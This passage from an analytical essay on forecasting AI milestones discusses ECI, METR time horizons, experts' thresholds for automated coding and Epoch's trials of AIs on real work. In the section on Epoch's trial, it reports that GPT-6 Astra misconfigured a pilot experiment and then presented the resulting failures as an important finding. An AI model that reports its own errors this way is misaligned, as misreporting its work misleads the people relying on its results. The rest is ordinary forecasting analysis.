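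Other forecasters use judgment to set a threshold, while the builders of a composite index use it to choose components, tests and pass marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues for taking its ten areas from existing psychology, since nobody can quietly narrow the list to whatever AIs happen to do well. But its developers still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the results. They also describe the tasks without fixing a set of questions and let anyone do the grading, so two careful graders could give the same AI different scores.

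The equal weights are easy to dispute, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that others could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI can score points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with other kinds of average. With a geometric mean, for example, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 0%.

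An AI reaches 100% only with full marks on every component, so changing the weights does not move that threshold, but it does change the trend toward it. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine components shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-4 would score 21% and GPT-5 44%, and the same calculation would give 2031. Two data points are far too few for a serious forecast, but in this example changing only the weights moves the projected date by more than two years.

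### Whether the units have to be equal

Epoch describes ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputed this in August 2026, in work supported by the research group Forethought. He argued that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal differences always stand for equal amounts, as they do on a thermometer.

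Lewis points out that Epoch assumed the S-shape of ECI's curve rather than discovering it. That shape determines how large a gain in capability a given rise in score represents. Ho and colleagues' own checks support him, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the results would show which AIs are more capable but not by how much.

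Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that it measures capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it. Lewis suggests that harder tasks take people exponentially longer, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the time horizon. Forecasters already allow for this to some extent by plotting the logarithm of the horizon.

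A threshold forecast can work on a scale without equal units. If every point above 150 on the ECI scale counted as two, the threshold would move with the scores, and AIs would still cross it on the same day. The forecast only requires that AIs higher on the scale are closer to the milestone and that their progress up the scale is predictable. Equal units do matter for claims such as that progress has doubled in speed or that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

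Lewis's argument is a stronger objection to predictions of the path. Forecasters often extend straight lines, but a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Lewis estimates that the horizon has doubled about once for every additional 6 percentage points of METR's task set that AIs could solve, so both the share of tasks solved and the logarithm of the horizon have risen fairly steadily. Both trends cannot continue for long, because seven more doublings would require another 42 percentage points, which is impossible for an AI that already solves more than 58% of the tasks. Forecasters can't tell from past results which trend to extend, so they need some other reason to expect steady doublings.

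The path also depends on which tasks test writers choose. They aim for tasks that the best current AIs can almost do, and since 2024 many new benchmarks have tested the multi-step reasoning that newer AIs are trained for. Lewis suspects that this explains some of the apparent acceleration that year. If so, a trend could bend because test writers chose different tasks, even if AI kept improving at the same rate. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time fell by a fifth. A cut of that size would shorten the 28-month wait in the example to about 22 months.

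## Whether one scale can order different milestones

A forecaster who puts several milestones on one scale also predicts the order in which AIs will reach them. If the threshold is one working year for AC and ten working years for TED-AI, then every AI that reaches TED-AI must already have reached AC. This prediction holds only if the skills the two milestones require improve together.

One scale can order different milestones only if two conditions hold. First, any AI that reaches a milestone must also have reached every milestone with a lower threshold. Second, every skill that a milestone requires must rise with the score in a fixed way, so that two AIs with the same score are equally good at coding, equally good at choosing experiments, and so on. The skills can still improve at different speeds. The threshold for a milestone is then the score at which the last of its required skills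 becomes good enough.

The definitions of some milestones fix their order. A SAR must qualify as an AC, so SAR cannot come before AC, whatever mix of skills AI develops. AC has no such fixed order relative to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. An AI might take over a company's coding while still lacking the long-term memory that their definition requires, or it might match a well-educated adult in all ten of their areas and still be unable to replace professional engineers.

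### When the mix of skills changes

Suppose a metric averages two skills, coding and research judgment, each scored in points. The best AI today has 60 points for coding and 40 for judgment, so the metric is 50. Coding has been rising by 12 points a year and judgment by 6, so the metric has been rising by 9. A milestone resembling SAR requires 80 points for coding and 55 for judgment.

At these rates, coding reaches its required level in 20 months and judgment in 30, so the milestone arrives at 30 months, when the metric is at 72.5. A forecaster who set the threshold at 72.5 would get the date right, even though one skill improves twice as fast as the other.

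Now suppose AI companies shift their efforts toward coding, which then rises by 15 points a year while judgment rises by only 3. The metric still gains 9 points a year and still reaches 72.5 in two and a half years. But judgment is then at 47.5 and needs another two and a half years to reach 55, so the forecast date is too early by that amount. Forecasters could not detect the error from the metric's trend, because the trend has not changed.

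| | Coding, points a year | Judgment, points a year | Metric reaches 72.5 | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 12 | 6 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Shift toward coding | 15 | 3 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Shift toward judgment | 9 | 9 | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |

A shift of the same size toward judgment brings the milestone forward by only about three months, because coding then becomes the last skill to be achieved. In this example, changing the mix can delay the milestone much more than it can speed it up.

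Such a change can also reverse the order of two milestones. Suppose one milestone depends only on coding and requires 80 points, while another depends only on judgment and requires 48. With the original mix, the judgment milestone arrives after 16 months and the coding milestone after 20. If companies shift toward coding, the coding milestone arrives after 16 months and the judgment milestone after 32.

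### Horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) was an early attempt to test whether real skills keep a steady mix. METR compared the trends on nine existing benchmarks with the trend on its own software tasks. The benchmarks included science questions, competition mathematics, programming problems, operating a computer and answering questions about videos. METR also used driving records from Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, counting an hour without the driver having to take over as success on a one-hour task.

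METR mostly combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people, rather than retesting the AIs or timing people on every benchmark. It then looked for the horizon that best fit each AI's scores. Some of the estimates were rough. For example, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, getting 24 right, and gave programming problems lengths of 8, 20 or 40 minutes based on his own practice for job interviews. Where a benchmark had only an overall score for each AI, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks.

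On science questions, mathematics and software, the best AIs of the time had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On METR's own tasks, which were in the middle of this group, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months. On computer-use tasks, AIs were about two years behind, but their horizons grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

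The levels are now out of date, since the software horizon had grown to about a work week by November 2026. The comparison between domains still helps separate differences that a single scale can handle from those it can't. A single scale can handle a constant lag. If computer use always trails software by two years, a milestone that requires computer use gets a higher threshold on the software scale.

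Different doubling times are a bigger problem. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 2.3-fold, so the ratio between them grows about 28-fold. Even within the range of two to six months, two skills that started level could be 16-fold apart after a year. As in the invented example, a forecaster could still find the right threshold if both rates stayed constant, but would have to know both.

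The study offers forecasters little evidence about the slowest skills. Operating a computer was the only benchmark domain with short horizons, so METR did not know whether skills that lag usually catch up or stagnate. It also noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in these benchmarks. Test writers may favor subjects in which they expect progress soon, which would make AI's skills seem to grow more uniformly than they do.

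AI systems can surpass humans at seemingly similar skills many years apart. METR notes that a computer program surpassed the best human chess players in 1997, but that Go took until 2016 and poker until 2017–2019. In 1997, no one could have predicted the other two dates from a scale of machine chess ability.

For some skills, a time horizon may not make sense. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. The questions are about equally long for short and long videos, so METR suspects that a longer video does not add many steps to the work. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a link between length and difficulty, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini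 on 3,000 questions from another benchmark that marks the part of each video needed for the answer. The length of that part made little or no difference to accuracy.

METR found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship to the price of the job. On a set of hard science questions, the time humans took predicted the results of weaker AIs but not those of the strongest. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the AIs, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. A milestone that depends on skills where task length does little to predict failure needs another measure, such as a plain percentage score.

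### Software that is easy to check

Horizons can differ just as much within software, as AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results an AI can easily check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public AIs had a 50% horizon of a month to several years on these tasks, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four.

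An AI can work on an easily checked programming task by first writing tests and then changing the program until it passes them. A bad decision does little damage, because a test fails and the AI tries something else. Easy checking also helps during training, since AI companies can reward correct results. Greenblatt distinguishes these tasks from ones that a company can grade during training but that the AI can't easily check for itself. He thinks being unable to check their own work hurts AIs' performance much more than the further step to tasks that are hard for anyone to grade.

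Part of his evidence comes from his own experiments. He wrote a program that coordinated AI agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He also gave the system an AI research task, to improve something that people had already optimized well. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

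The research task left less room for improvement, so the two results are not directly comparable. Greenblatt also did not disclose the software projects, and his horizons are judgments from a few trials, not measurements like METR's. But even his lower figures would change a forecast substantially. Twenty times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the AIs he used, is 240 hours, well above the threshold for one-month AI. So AI had probably reached that milestone on this kind of software by March 2026, while the trend on METR's tasks implies a date in the summer of 2027.

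A horizon therefore depends on the kind of task as much as on the AI. A forecaster who says that AC requires a horizon of one year also has to say which tasks the year refers to. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20-fold difference in horizon between two kinds of task corresponds to almost 16 months of progress, and a 100-fold difference corresponds to two years.

Greenblatt also gives a reason to expect the mix of skills to change. In his experience, AIs have poor judgment in many areas, and it is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that judgment comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, or from later training in the specific area. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If companies get most of their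 gains from training on tasks with checkable results, coding will improve faster than judgment, much as in the second row of the table. However, he thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would narrow the difference.

### Trying AI on Epoch's own work

Giving AIs somebody's actual job is another way to look for skills that a metric misses. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the company's own benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet AI's economic effects remained small. Ho argued that this was because benchmark tasks have to be clean and self-contained so that researchers can run them quickly and often, while real work is messier.

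Ho picked three tasks from work at Epoch and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI to do each one. One was to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model, which Ho guessed would take a person several days. The AI's version worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. Another was to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The last was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. One AI could not copy the text properly, and another copied it but made up the footnotes.

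Ho gave AI an even chance of completing the website task by about late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by late 2028 or early 2029. He therefore expected AI to manage the two-hour copying task later than the website, which takes days. These were one person's guesses, but they show how ranking tasks by how long they take people can put them in the wrong order when they require different skills.

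Epoch expanded the experiment in October 2026. Six AIs each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each AI received about as much background as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

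In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AIs' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best AIs, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision. Hong and her co-authors warn that this score does not put AI 65% of the way to automation, since the AIs may have met the easier requirements first.

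The AIs did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AIs and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the AIs instead of a mistake in its own setup. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

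In November, Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

These failures alone do not contradict a single scale. The standard for an Epoch employee could correspond to an ECI score that no AI has reached yet, and future AIs might meet it as their scores rise. An AI that did the work better despite a lower ECI score would clearly contradict a single scale. The results do show that leading on ECI is a poor guide to how far an AI is from doing a particular job, because ECI has no threshold for that job until someone tests the work itself.

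Such a threshold is hard to set because AI's ability varies between tasks. Before the October results, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI still can't do other parts of the job, so each part has its own threshold, and the threshold for the whole job is that of the last part AI learns to do. People may not know in advance which part that is. Ho expects that as AI takes over some tasks, employees will move to others that nobody had thought of as obstacles. For example, an AI that can prepare good questions for a podcast may still be unable to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

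### Why AC needs less from the scale than AGI

Defenders of a single scale can point to the correlation between benchmarks in different subjects, which would be unlikely if skills developed independently. The best AIs also tend to have fairly similar scores across subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares versions of ECI limited to one subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. That three-point software gap equals only about two and a half months of progress if software scores rise at about 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the overall index.

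Larger differences can appear in tests that are closer to paid work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they rated it bad at software engineering. A forecaster who used the overall ranking to decide which AI was closest to AC could pick the wrong one.

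Correlation is also weaker support than it seems, since skills can correlate simply because they improve over the same period. In the invented example, coding and judgment rise in perfect correlation before the shift and again after it, but the forecast is wrong by two and a half years. To trust a threshold, a forecaster needs evidence that the relationship between the skills will stay the same, which past correlations can't provide.

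The better defense of a single scale is that some milestones don't require many different skills. AC is about software, and so are most of METR's tasks. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap does not seem to be growing rapidly. If the gap stays stable, a forecaster can allow for it by raising the threshold by 1 to 1.6 doublings, or about four to six months at the November 2026 pace.

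AC requires some judgment. Greenblatt found that on loosely specified software tasks, AIs were often limited mainly by their sense of good software design, which is harder to train than the ability to pass tests. SAR requires more judgment because it also depends on research taste. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought that at the current rate of improvement, AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of top human experts. Yet he expected AI to handle software tasks requiring years of human work by the end of that year.

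How much the slowest skills matter for AGI depends on the definition. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, although it is still well behind people in some important areas. An AI could meet a definition based on "most" tasks while a few skills lagged far behind. TED-AI allows almost no such gaps, so its date depends on the slowest skills, for which METR's comparison of domains had the least data.

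## Choosing a time-horizon threshold by expert judgment

METR's tasks suit AC better than they suit most other milestones, but a forecaster still has to decide how long an AI's time horizon must be before a company could do without human programmers. No AI has reached that point, so forecasters have mostly relied on informed guesses. Their guesses for full coding automation range from about 250 working hours to about 250,000. That thousandfold range is ten doublings, or more than three years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

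### METR's one-month threshold

Kwa and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a length first. They wanted to know when AI might be able to produce great economic value, or do catastrophic harm, without human help, and they settled on a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because it is long enough for many very valuable projects, including those at which Ngo expected a one-month AGI to beat people, and partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. An AI that could work on something for that long might learn a company's code and habits as a new employee does, and then do work that depends on that knowledge.

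Neither reason makes 167 hours a natural boundary. Kwa and colleagues cite a range for onboarding of a few weeks to more than a year. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so an AI could reach a one-month horizon on them without learning how a particular company works. A fixed threshold is still practical because it doesn't have to be estimated. This kept Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the arrival of one-month AI to about two years, although the interval left out possible changes in the trend.

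Some AI researchers have a shorter length in mind. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Four described progress toward automated AI research as a move from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more. One scientist at a leading AI company guessed that the 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. METR's November 2026 figures give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours, but none of the AIs that Epoch tested that month met Epoch's standard for an employee.

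Another interviewee, a forecasting researcher, described to Field and colleagues a general problem with "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or AI companies. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for, the researcher said. Forecasters face a similar trade-off between METR's exact threshold and AC, which would be a definite change at an AI company but has no known time horizon.

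### Two thresholds for a superhuman coder

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. They first asked what horizon would be enough for an AI that worked at human speed and cost, then added time for it to become faster and cheaper. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two working years).

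Lifland got to 10 years in two steps. He first imagined tasks taken from real work at an AI company, measured by how long the best programmers would take with strong incentives to be quick. He thought an SC would need a horizon of six months on those tasks, with an interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects.

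Lifland then multiplied the six months by 20 to convert them to METR's scale, for two main reasons. First, METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, especially poor feedback, so an AI's horizon at a company could be much shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks. Second, the people METR timed were competent but not the best in the world, not always specialists, and new to the code. When people work more slowly, METR counts the task as longer, which inflates the AI's horizon. Lifland expected unfamiliarity with the code to matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn. He also saw a reason to lower the threshold, since some of METR's scoring programs are stricter than real work requires. He gave no calculation that turns these considerations into a factor of 20.

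Jurkovic started from METR's finding that its human contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon exceeded that. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. He thought ten years, Lifland's median, was a sensible upper limit on the task length an SC would have to handle.

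Both arguments have weak points. The contractors' 90 minutes probably understates human ability, since METR's pay scheme encouraged them to give up early. An AI that automates large parts of the work with some help also falls short of an SC, which must handle any coding task that the company's best engineer can. Lifland's reasoning follows the definition more closely, but an interval from one month to 1,200 years rules out very little.

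Both forecasters required an 80% success rate, which is higher than Lifland would expect from the programmers the SC replaces. METR times tasks using only successful attempts, and he required the AI to be at least as quick and cheap as those attempts. By that standard, equally skilled people would succeed somewhat less than half the time. But people who run out of time can often finish if given more, while the AIs of 2025 mostly could not. For an AI with such uneven skills, Lifland thought the required rate might be above 90%. He lowered it to 80% because an SC should be good at planning and correcting its mistakes, and because METR already published 80% horizons.

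The allowance for speed and cost came from past price trends. Lifland estimated that an AI working at human speed and cost would need 6.9 months to become 30 times faster and cheaper. He cut this to about four months because AIs were already several times faster and cheaper than people on METR's tasks. In December 2025 he corrected the reasoning behind the 6.9-month estimate. An SC has to be 30 times as numerous as the engineers, which is not the same as being 30 times cheaper. He treated a 30-fold gain in speed as equivalent to having 900 (30²) times as many workers, so an SC requires the equivalent of 27,000 (30 × 900) times as much labor. With that correction, his estimate would have been between 0.7 and 1.9 years. Finally, the forecasters subtracted a median of 1.2 months because AI companies have better models than the ones they have released.

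Although their thresholds differed by a factor of about 80, both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. One reason is that in many of their simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the doubling time was 4.5 months in March 2025 and shrank this way, the 6.3 doublings between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's would take less than eight months, compared with 28 months at a constant pace.

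### Gaps instead of one threshold

Lifland put more weight on a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". In the first method, he had raised the required horizon to allow for the differences between test tasks and real work. In the second, the forecasters listed those differences and estimated how long AI would take to overcome each one.

The starting point is an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic defined mastery as an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best person could get with eight hours for each problem. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then described a series of milestones between such an AI and an SC, each strictly harder than the last, and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their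 own estimates. The table gives the medians.

| Step | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase size | Projects involving files with up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | The same work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
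| Parallel projects | Work on several codebases that have to fit together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The forecasters' simulation combined the full ranges of uncertainty and allowed AI to speed up research. It gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

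Some of the steps are loosely based on data. For codebase size, Lifland treated the larger projects as equivalent to a fourfold increase in code. In METR's tasks, code size grows in proportion to human time, so a fourfold increase corresponds to two doublings of the horizon. He allowed three months for each doubling, then halved the total because only one aspect of the work was getting harder.

The effect of missing feedback was harder to estimate. RE-Bench lets AIs check their scores without limit, and they did so about ten times as often as human experts. Jurkovic found that AIs lagged by 7 or 15 months on METR's messier tasks, depending on task length. He expected AI to have closed much of that gap by the time it could handle very long projects, so he settled on three months. Lifland started with the value of making many attempts and keeping the best, scaled it up for work that is very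 hard to evaluate, and scaled it down for progress made in earlier steps. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges and accepted the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed roughly right.

The second method still needs a horizon threshold, because its first step ends when the AI can do tasks that take about a month. The forecasters' 80% interval for that length ran from 8 to 1,000 hours. The method's advantage is that it shows where people disagree. FutureSearch expected the horizon step to take less time than Lifland did, and every other step to take more. With a single threshold, this disagreement would have appeared only as a higher number of hours. Each step also describes an ability that someone could test, although Lifland and Jurkovic noted that suitable benchmarks did not exist yet.

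Breaking up the threshold did not prevent other errors in the forecast. A bug in the code overstated how much AI would speed up research before SC, which changed the model's median by about nine months. After other corrections in May 2025, Lifland's median from this method moved to March 2030.

### From a horizon to effective compute

The AI Futures Project went back to a single horizon threshold in December 2025, but its AI Futures Model makes the horizon depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. In the simplest forecasts, the horizon grows with calendar time, so AI reaches the threshold on schedule even if companies can no longer afford to expand as fast.

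The calculation has four steps:

1. The model estimates how effective compute has grown and matches it with the horizons of past AIs.
2. It extends that relationship until the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold. The effective compute at that point is the amount required for AC.
3. It draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at the AC requirement and also has to fit the forecaster's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
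4. It simulates the growth of computing power, the human workforce and AI's own contribution to research. AC arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

The threshold therefore also affects progress before AC is reached. A higher threshold stretches out the curve in the third step, so AI takes over coding more gradually and helps research less along the way. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, one of its developers explained that the horizon was used only to set the effective compute for AC. The team would have liked to use other methods as well, but ran out of time before the launch.

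Kokotajlo wondered in the post whether AC would require an 80% horizon of as little as one month or as much as 100 years. He settled on three years, while Lifland chose 125. Kwa, the METR researcher, called both figures "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste became the main limits on progress. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill. Another commenter defended high thresholds as allowing for tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and METR's tasks hardly test.

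| Forecaster | Milestone | Success rate | Threshold | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | One-month AI | 50% | 1 month | 167 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | SC | 80% | 1.5 months | about 250 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | SC | 80% | 10 years | 20,000 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AC | 80% | 3 years | 6,000 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AC | 80% | 1 year | 2,000 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AC | 80% | 125 years | 250,000 |

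Lifland's threshold rose more than 12-fold between April 2025 and April 2026, even though AC is an easier milestone than SC. AC's weaker requirements for speed and numbers do not explain the change, because his 10-year threshold for SC also left out speed and cost. Both figures describe an AI that can do all of a company's coding at human speed.

In April 2026, Lifland told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog why he thought his threshold was so much higher than Kokotajlo's. One reason was that Kokotajlo believed AC could be less reliable. Accepting a lower success rate can make a large difference to the required horizon. Redwood Research's Greenblatt, for example, expected AIs at the end of 2026 to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days.

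The two also counted teamwork differently. If 50 engineers spend two and a half years on a project, a forecaster could call it a 2.5-year task or a 125-year task. METR describes the time horizon as an amount of serial labor, meaning work done one step after another. That description favors the shorter count if the engineers can divide up the project. But most large projects are only partly divisible, and METR has no tasks of this kind that could settle how to count them.

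Kokotajlo also argued that an AC does not need to be capable of the longest tasks on the day it arrives. If AI improves quickly enough, its time horizon will have passed ten years before anyone needs it to finish a ten-year task. Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this reasoning. The argument seems to change the milestone from an AI that can already do all the coding to one that will be able to by the time the work is due.

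Raising the threshold from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years moved the model's date for AC from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven extra doublings added only 14 months because the model assumed that doublings would get faster. Kokotajlo points out that a forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time might also have to change the threshold, since the assumption affects what a given horizon means.

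Thresholds this long are also hard to interpret. METR noted in January 2026 that a three-year horizon might mean an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job independently. None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so its data cannot show which meaning is right. Two forecasters could therefore both choose three years but have different capabilities in mind.

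### Lowering the threshold after Claude Opus 4.6

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update attributed Kokotajlo's new one-year threshold to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower threshold was probably not the main cause, because Lifland's median moved by at least as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change to his threshold. Both men also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

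Kokotajlo kept the same definition of AC but changed his estimate of the time horizon at which AI would meet it. New evidence can justify such a change. Suppose a forecaster expects AIs with a 12-hour horizon to make programmers 20% more productive, but the actual gain is 60%. Each hour on METR's scale then corresponds to more practical usefulness than the forecaster thought, so a shorter horizon may be enough for AC.

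But the new evidence has to be about how useful a model is at a given horizon. If Opus 4.6 was impressive only because it could do longer tasks, its horizon already captured that. The April update added the model's horizon to the trend and shortened the doubling time partly because of new models' results. Lowering the threshold because of the same results would count the evidence twice. The project did describe a surge in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents that might be bigger than the change in the horizon trend, which would suggest that agents had also become more useful at a given horizon. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But without an earlier prediction of how useful an AI with Opus 4.6's horizon would be, it is hard to tell how much of this should have been a surprise.

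Opus 4.6 was also far from either threshold. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so even the new threshold of 2,000 hours was almost 11 doublings away. Watching it work could reveal a lot about tasks that take an hour or a day, but much less about whether AC requires a horizon of one year or three. The change from three years to one is less than two doublings, which is small given that Kokotajlo and Lifland differed by seven.

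A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the definition of AC because no company will ever have to choose between firing its programmers and giving up AI. The reader could not tell whether a company reaches AC when losing all its programmers would be a catastrophe, a serious setback or hardly noticeable. Kokotajlo acknowledged the weakness but replied that the alternatives he had considered all seemed worse. The model defines AC more precisely, but a company would still need to run an unusual experiment to find out whether it had reached AC, so forecasters may never get a clear result to check their thresholds against.

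Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that people "disagree wildly" about the capability needed for full coding automation. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get a date in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said forecasters have to rely on intuition until they find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend and interpret.

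Forecasters can at least make it harder to choose a threshold that gives the date they already expect. Before setting the growth curve for the newer model, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various increases in the horizon would be, without looking at what those judgments implied for the curve. Before a new AI model comes out, forecasters could similarly record what an AI with a given horizon should be able to do at a company, and how they would revise the threshold if it did more or less. Kokotajlo's change would be easier to judge if he had made such a record before Opus 4.6 came out.

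## Deriving thresholds from the lengths of tasks in real jobs

A forecaster can use the lengths of a job's tasks to calculate, rather than guess, the time horizon an AI would need to complete a chosen share of the work. In February 2026, METR suggested that forecasters could estimate how fast automation rises by combining time horizons with a guess at the distribution of tasks, perhaps corrected for the difference between benchmarks and real work. The calculated horizon can change by a factor of 75 depending on whether the forecaster counts tasks or working hours.

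### The integral

The calculation combines two curves. The first, *f*(*t*), describes the job: it gives the share of tasks that take a person about *t* hours. The second, *p*(*t*, *h*), is the success curve of an AI with a 50% horizon of *h*, and gives its chance of completing a task of that length. Multiplying the two at every length and adding up the results gives the share of tasks the AI covers:

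share of tasks = ∫ *p*(*t*, *h*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

To get the share of working hours, each task has to count in proportion to its length:

share of hours = ∫ *t* *p*(*t*, *h*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *t* *f*(*t*) d*t*

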